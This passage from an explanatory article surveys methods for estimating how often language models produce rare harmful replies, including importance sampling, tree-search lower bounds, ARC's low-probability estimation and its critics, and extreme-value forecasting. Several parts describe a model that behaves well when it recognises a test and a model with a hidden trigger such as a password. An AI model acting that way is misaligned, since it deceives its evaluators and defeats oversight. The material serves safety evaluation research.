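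Angell and colleagues limit the weight's growth in two ways. The first is to mix a share of the original model's probabilities into each step. With a 10% share, the weight can still grow by a factor of up to 10 per token, or 10¹⁰⁰ over 100 tokens. The second is to switch to the original model after the first few tokens, so that later tokens don't change the weight. They use an automatic search to set the strength of each method.

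The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. The comparison leaves out requests for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful reply, so it tests the method only down to probabilities of about 10⁻⁴. Some published estimates are far lower. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated risk was 5×10⁻¹², while the riskiest of 25 innocent rewordings had an estimated risk of 1.5×10⁻³. Ordinary sampling supports the high estimates for rewordings but can't be used to check the 5×10⁻¹². For the same question, the method gave Qwen2.5-7B a risk of exactly zero, which can only mean that the method found no harmful reply.

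These estimates can provide a guaranteed lower bound on the failure probability, but not an upper bound. The estimate is never negative and equals the true value on average, so the probability that it exceeds 20 times the true value is at most 5%. One twentieth of the estimate is therefore a valid lower bound at 95% confidence, as long as the tester fixed the proposal before drawing the samples. There is no comparable limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true value.

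### Proving that harm is possible

A lower bound can even be certain, with no δ. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* treats everything a model could write in reply to one prompt as a tree. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities along its path. The judge must treat harm as permanent, so that once the opening of a reply is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too. The method then works as follows:

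1. Take 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt from an unrestricted model, and subtract the average internal activity for one group from that for the other. The result is a "harmful direction".
2. Score each unfinished text by its probability and by how closely the model's internal activity lines up with that direction.
3. Extend the text with the highest score by its 10 or 20 most likely next tokens.
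4. When the judge marks a text as harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it.

The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, because the texts are distinct and any harmful texts not yet found could only raise it. A badly chosen direction makes the search less productive but never makes the bound false. (The printed pseudocode doesn't remove finished branches in its final stage, and a program needs that step to avoid counting a reply twice.)

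For most prompts, the experiments used lists of forbidden words to judge outputs. The table compares the search with ordinary sampling when each was limited to generating 1,000 tokens. The model's probabilities were left unscaled, and there were 20 candidate tokens per step.

| Model and request | Sampling, 95% interval | Tree search, lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 0–28% | 3×10⁻¹⁴ |
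| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of an explosive | 0–5% | 4×10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ingredients of an explosive | 0–7% | 2×10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ways to rob a bank | 0.06–13% | 8×10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tools for hacking Wi-Fi | 2.7–24% | 6×10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first three rows, sampling found nothing, while the search found harmful replies, which proved that harm was possible and gave developers examples to train against. In the last two, sampling a few dozen ordinary replies gave a far higher lower bound than the search did, about 50 trillion times higher for Wi-Fi hacking. Harmful replies can be common even when each wording is extremely rare, and the search adds up the probabilities of only the wordings it reaches, so a lower bound of 10⁻¹⁶ is not evidence that a model is safe.

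The same tree could in principle give an upper bound, since the probability of harm is at most 1 minus the total probability of all replies shown to be safe. But this usually requires checking far too many replies. If each token has a probability of about a half, a particular 100-token reply has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and covering 99.9% of the total probability would take around 10³⁰ replies. The bound is practical when a model nearly always answers in the same words. If it gives one fixed refusal with a probability of 99.95%, that probability alone proves that the risk for that prompt is at most 0.05%. The bound doesn't apply to other prompts, and the rewordings above show how much the risk can change from one to the next.

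### Estimating a failure nobody can find

The probability of a failure can sometimes be estimated easily even when no search could feasibly find an input that causes it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs a scrambled 256-bit code, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that code.

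*Low-probability estimation* tries to do something similar for harmful behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, set out the idea in 2024 in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. Suppose a neural network judge flags an action only if 20 internal features are all unusually strong. If each is strong on 1% of inputs and they are independent, the probability of a flag is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Calculating this doesn't require finding an input that triggers a flag.

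The simplest general version of the estimator starts from the mean and covariance of the inputs. It then approximates the mean and covariance after each successive layer of the model and the judge, and the final layer gives the probability of harm. ARC mainly hopes to catch a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Such a model would occasionally mistake a real situation for a test or the reverse, and even a tiny rate of deliberate harm should exceed the rate at which a harmless model causes a catastrophe by accident.

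ARC itself calls the layer-by-layer version fundamentally flawed. For example, one layer might calculate a complicated yes/no function of the input, and the next might calculate it again and check whether the two answers agree. They always agree, but an estimator that doesn't retain how the first answer depends on the input treats them as two independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

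Wu and Hilton tested early methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, such as random Python fragments or Spanish words, and a "failure" meant that the model ranked one particular token as the most likely next token. They found the true probabilities, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method was then limited to 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these events even once.

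Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling that used the network's gradients to find inputs that make the token more likely. A third split the network's final internal state in each run into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. A fourth fitted a bell curve to the token's score. Importance sampling did best, followed by recombination, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing a constant.

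That ranking depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Many estimates were exactly zero, so they first adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the known answers, which a real tester wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the tests without this adjustment. For the rarest events, the importance sampling estimates often collapsed to zero, and the recombination estimates were too high.

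Parulekar and Liu added a method that reaches a rare event in stages, so an event of probability 10⁻⁹ might be split into nine steps, each with probability one tenth. It works on the network's internal states instead of its inputs. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the other model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination did best because it erred toward overestimates. Parulekar and Liu state that their estimates are not certified bounds. The internal states come from a fitted distribution, and some may not correspond to any possible text.

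ARC's later work beats sampling, but on a much easier problem. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study simple networks with random, untrained weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method calculates how the distribution changes through the layers without running any input, and it tracks more than the mean and covariance. Using about as much compute as 5,695 samples, it had a relative error below 30% for probabilities near 2×10⁻⁶, a hundred times below what that many samples can detect. Doing this for trained networks remains an open problem, and they expect it to require a record of the training.

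### Doubts about the programme

The essay *Low Probability Estimation*, by a former ARC researcher, sets out the case against it. One objection is that the probability of failure depends on how people write prompts, and the network's weights may contain no information about that. Suppose an AI fails when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once, and each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is 8×10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2×10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher.

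ARC's usual answer, according to the essay, is that an estimate needs to be only as good as the model's own information. If training shaped a model to cause harm in some situation, the training process had access to the relevant information, and an estimator that follows the training could use it too. ARC gives the same answer to the complexity-theory result that accurate estimates for arbitrary functions are at least NP-hard, and so probably infeasible to compute. The essay's author spent a year at ARC trying to understand what matching the model's information means and still can't explain it. The author argues that if it means extracting a probability that the model explicitly uses in its plans, the task becomes the older problem of reading a model's beliefs, and tracking distributions through layers doesn't help with that.

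Another objection concerns a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. Any input distribution a tester writes today gives the right factors practically zero probability, so even a perfect estimate of the failure probability would be practically zero. ARC acknowledges this kind of case and has no worked-out solution.

The author also doubts that the method can ever work on realistic questions, such as how often ChatGPT would end a long reply to ten random words with a death threat. The evidence so far doesn't settle this, but it gives little reason for confidence, because the method has succeeded only on untrained networks or on single tokens from models with at most four layers. The author is more hopeful about using rough estimates as a training signal, because an estimate that falls when the model gets safer could be useful even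 if it is wrong as a probability.

### Extrapolating from the largest risks

Rare failures can be forecast without a theory of the network's internals. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. It then uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small sample to the much larger number of prompts that users will send.

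Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, 100 have a risk above 10⁻⁸, ten above 10⁻⁷ and one above 10⁻⁶. Each time the risk threshold rises tenfold, a tenth as many prompts exceed it. If the pattern continues, one prompt in a million has a risk above 10⁻³. This pattern is a *Gumbel tail*, which means that the share of prompts above a level falls exponentially as the level rises on a suitable scale, here the logarithm of the risk.

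The forecast depends heavily on that shape. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve, is another option. When fitted to the first and last of the three counts, it nearly matches the middle one too, so the sample gives little basis for choosing between the two shapes. But under the log-normal distribution, the one-in-a-million risk is about 7×10⁻⁵, 14 times lower than under the original shape, and the share of prompts with a risk above 10⁻³ is about 3 in a billion, 300 times lower.

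The published experiments show the same pattern. The log-normal method moderately underestimated the most extreme risks, so it severely underestimated how many prompts would exceed a given risk. The Gumbel method predicted those frequencies well in every setting, even for levels of risk that none of the test prompts had reached. But the tests measured the probability of specific keywords or texts, because sampling enough replies to measure harm directly would have taken too much compute.

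Angell and colleagues filled that gap with their importance-sampling estimates. They took 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, used 30% to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%, and found the forecasts accurate. With 25 rewordings per request, a random split puts versions of nearly every request in both parts, so this tests forecasts for new wordings, not for new requests.

Even a forecast with a good record has no guaranteed error rate, because no sample can confirm the shape of the tail beyond the largest value sampled. The forecast also assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the worst prompts are extreme cases of ordinary risk. A hidden trigger breaks the second assumption. If a model is harmless on everything except one password, the risks of the other prompts lie on the same curve as they would without the password.
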